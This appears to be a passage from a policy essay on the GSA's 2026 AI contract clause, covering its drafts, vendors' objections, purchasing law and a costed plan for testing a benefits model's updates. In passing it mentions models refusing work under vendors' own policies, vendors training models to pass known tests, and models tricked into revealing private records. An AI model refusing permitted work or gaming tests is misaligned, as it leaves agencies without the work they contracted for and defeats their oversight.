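The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), included many of the powers an agency needs. Before replacing a model, a contractor had to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the new one alongside the old. The agency could run its own tests on the system as its staff used it and export its data in open formats. The contractor also had to give the government a way to oversee the system and trace its steps.

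The June revision kept parallel access. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that it also strengthened the duty to give notice. A contractor would have to notify the agency 30 days before a planned replacement or material change to a model. In an emergency, it could act first but would have to report the change immediately and describe any way to undo it. The revision also kept a ban on models that refuse work because of the vendor's own discretionary policies, which was the issue in the Anthropic dispute.

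| Term | March draft | June draft | Final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI | Large language models, with exceptions | Products in which a large language model is a material feature |
| Parallel access to a new model | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Kept | 30 and 15 days |
| Notice of a change that makes the system less accurate or safe | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it |
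| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down, if the agency ends the contract for cause | Reasonable costs | Capped, but at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, but it isn't yet a permanent regulation. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes as essentially a policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service,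 so a vendor can't use those terms to cancel these rights.

The final clause has weaknesses that matter for delegation. The contractor must only make "reasonable efforts" to provide parallel access. The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies a harmful change, which may be long after the change took effect. The clause also requires a summary of the system's recorded steps, such as which documents it consulted, but Zava notes that the clause states this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A summary could show that the system had read the nurse's report without showing why it proposed 17 hours.

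According to Zava, when the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and any model it customised for the government, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects privacy, but an agency with pending appeals should first copy its records and order the contractor to preserve the customised model. Otherwise it could lose its only way to find out how the system would have treated a corrected file.

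GSA recognized that an update could be dangerous. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* reports that when GSA published the June draft, it asked whether the clause dealt adequately with changes that could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". But GSA asked this only about foreign ownership or control, even though an American vendor's update can change people's benefits just as quietly.

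### The vendors' case

Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft. Other companies wanted changes, and many of their complaints had little to do with updates. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the political neutrality rules and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA gave way on much of this, cutting most of the neutrality language and exempting fully open models from some of the rules on foreign control.

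The vendors' strongest argument about updates is that the company selling a system to the government often doesn't control the underlying model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that most contractors are in this position and can't compel a developer to disclose a model's intermediate steps. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) says small firms face a particular difficulty because they may build on platforms that change often and would have to report each relevant change.

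The final clause partly reflects this argument. If another company retires the model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and use its best efforts to provide the replacement. That is fair to a reseller but leaves the agency with little protection. An agency that depends on a reseller should read the developer's retirement policy before it signs.

Cost is a reasonable concern too. A vendor that keeps an old version running for one agency will probably pass on the expense. If the terms are too demanding, some companies may not bid, and the agency could end up with a worse system.

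A vendor that discovers its model can be tricked into revealing private records shouldn't have to wait 30 days to fix the problem. The June draft's emergency exception was sensible, provided that vendors can't use it for routine updates.

Vendors and the government both want to keep secrets. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted GSA to use widely available tests instead of its own undisclosed ones. Undisclosed tests make it harder for a vendor to find and fix faults, but a vendor that has read a test in advance could train a model to pass it. An agency could resolve this by publishing what it measures and keeping the test files private.

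According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's June draft exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets. The exemption does little harm where an agency can learn what it needs from tests. A vendor may also have good reason to hide how it trained its model. But the exemption would do much more harm if the vendor could claim that the penalty its system assigns to giving someone too little care was a trade secret, because that penalty is a decision about how the state treats people.

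### Can an agency ask for more than other customers get?

James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* that purchasing law prevents agencies from getting the information they need. Agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which directs them to buy commercial products where they can, largely on the terms other customers get. Those customers don't usually receive a model's training data or audit logs.

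Goodwin and Salem think an agency that uses AI to help write rules generally can't both buy the model under Part 12 and give the reasoned explanations the Administrative Procedure Act requires.

The main example is SweetREX, a tool created by an economics undergraduate. DOGE used it in 2025 to review more than 1,000 sections of the housing department's regulations, as part of a plan to eliminate half of all federal rules. It reportedly also wrote all of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's deregulations. SweetREX ran mainly on Google's Gemini model, so the government probably didn't fully know how Google had trained it. Staff had to treat SweetREX's recommendations as presumptively correct and justify any disagreement in writing.

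Goodwin and Salem want agencies to buy AI for such work under Part 15 of the FAR, which lets them negotiate terms for each purchase. They accept that this is slower and would be excessive for routine commercial goods. They also think that OMB's memos and GSA's clause can't solve the problem as long as agencies buy the AI under Part 12.

The final GSA clause is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because it puts unusual terms into commercial purchases and overrides vendors' own conditions. GSA's compromises during drafting, such as the June draft's protection for trade secrets, support a weaker version. Part 15 would give an agency more freedom to ask for information, but a vendor with many other customers could still refuse. Regulators have also proposed new versions of both Parts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

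Different purchasing rules wouldn't have fixed the worst feature of SweetREX, which was the instruction that staff presume the model is right. An agency could know everything about a model's training and still give that instruction.

Agencies also need to know what to ask for. After its 2026 review of AI purchases, GAO recommended that agencies collect lessons from them and apply those lessons to later purchases. This modest step would help because an agency negotiating alone may not know which terms a vendor has already accepted elsewhere.

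### What would have caught the home-care update

The home-care vendor's update changed 15% of proposals but left the average the same. The GSA clause might not have helped even a federal agency in this position. It covers systems built on large language models, and a model that only predicts hours from assessment data isn't a large language model. The March draft would have covered both kinds of model. Even where the clause applies, the vendor has to give the seven-day notice only if it identifies a material increase in bias, weaker safeguards or worse performance. The home-care vendor might have found that the new version was slightly more accurate overall, and so given no notice.

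Access to the old and new versions at the same time would have revealed the change. The agency could have run the previous month's 2,000 files through both, found the 300 that got different figures, and sorted them by medical condition. It would then have seen that people with spinal injuries had lost hours and people with dementia had gained them. An agency making this comparison should also check the old version's answers in the rerun against those it gave originally, to see how much they vary by chance.

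This comparison wouldn't show which version was better. Caseworkers could reassess 25 people from each group without seeing either figure. Suppose their assessments typically differ from a correct proposal by about 5 hours in either direction (the standard deviation). The average for 25 people would then have a standard error of 5/√25, or 1 hour, which should be small enough to show which of two versions four hours apart is closer to the caseworkers' judgment. The director could accept the update, reject it or order different penalties, and in each case a public official would have made the decision.

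The cost might look like this:

| Step | Cost per update |
|---|---|
| Running 2,000 files through both versions, at 25 cents a file each time | $1,000 |
| An analyst's comparison, 40 hours at $50 | $2,000 |
| Reassessing 50 people, 150 hours at $40 | $6,000 |
| Keeping the old version for an extra month | $15,000 |
| Total | $24,000 |

Testing three updates a year would cost $72,000. If an hour of care costs $30, the untested update would, after a year, have moved $216,000 worth of care every week. These prices are invented, but the vendor would have to charge many times more for the old version before testing became poor value.

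Staff time is a tighter limit than money. The agency has only 140 hours a month for reviewing proposals, so during a 15-day test of a "minor" version, staff could reassess about 23 people, and that would leave no time to check ordinary proposals. The contract should allow 30 days to test any version that changes more than a small share of proposals, whatever the vendor calls it.

The agency also needs protection against changes the vendor doesn't announce. It could choose 20 old files at random and run them every morning, for $5 a day. If an update altered 15% of proposals, the chance that at least one of the 20 would change is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. The test would catch the update only after it had gone live, so the agency would need to hold new awards for at least a day and be able to return to the old version.

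The most expensive protection is the ability to operate without the vendor. Assessing 2,000 people a month by hand would take 6,000 hours, or $240,000 at $40 an hour. The agency could avoid most of that cost by continuing existing awards while the system was suspended and having caseworkers assess only new applicants and people whose needs had grown. Writing that rule into the programme would cost little, and the agency could then refuse a bad update and still provide care.
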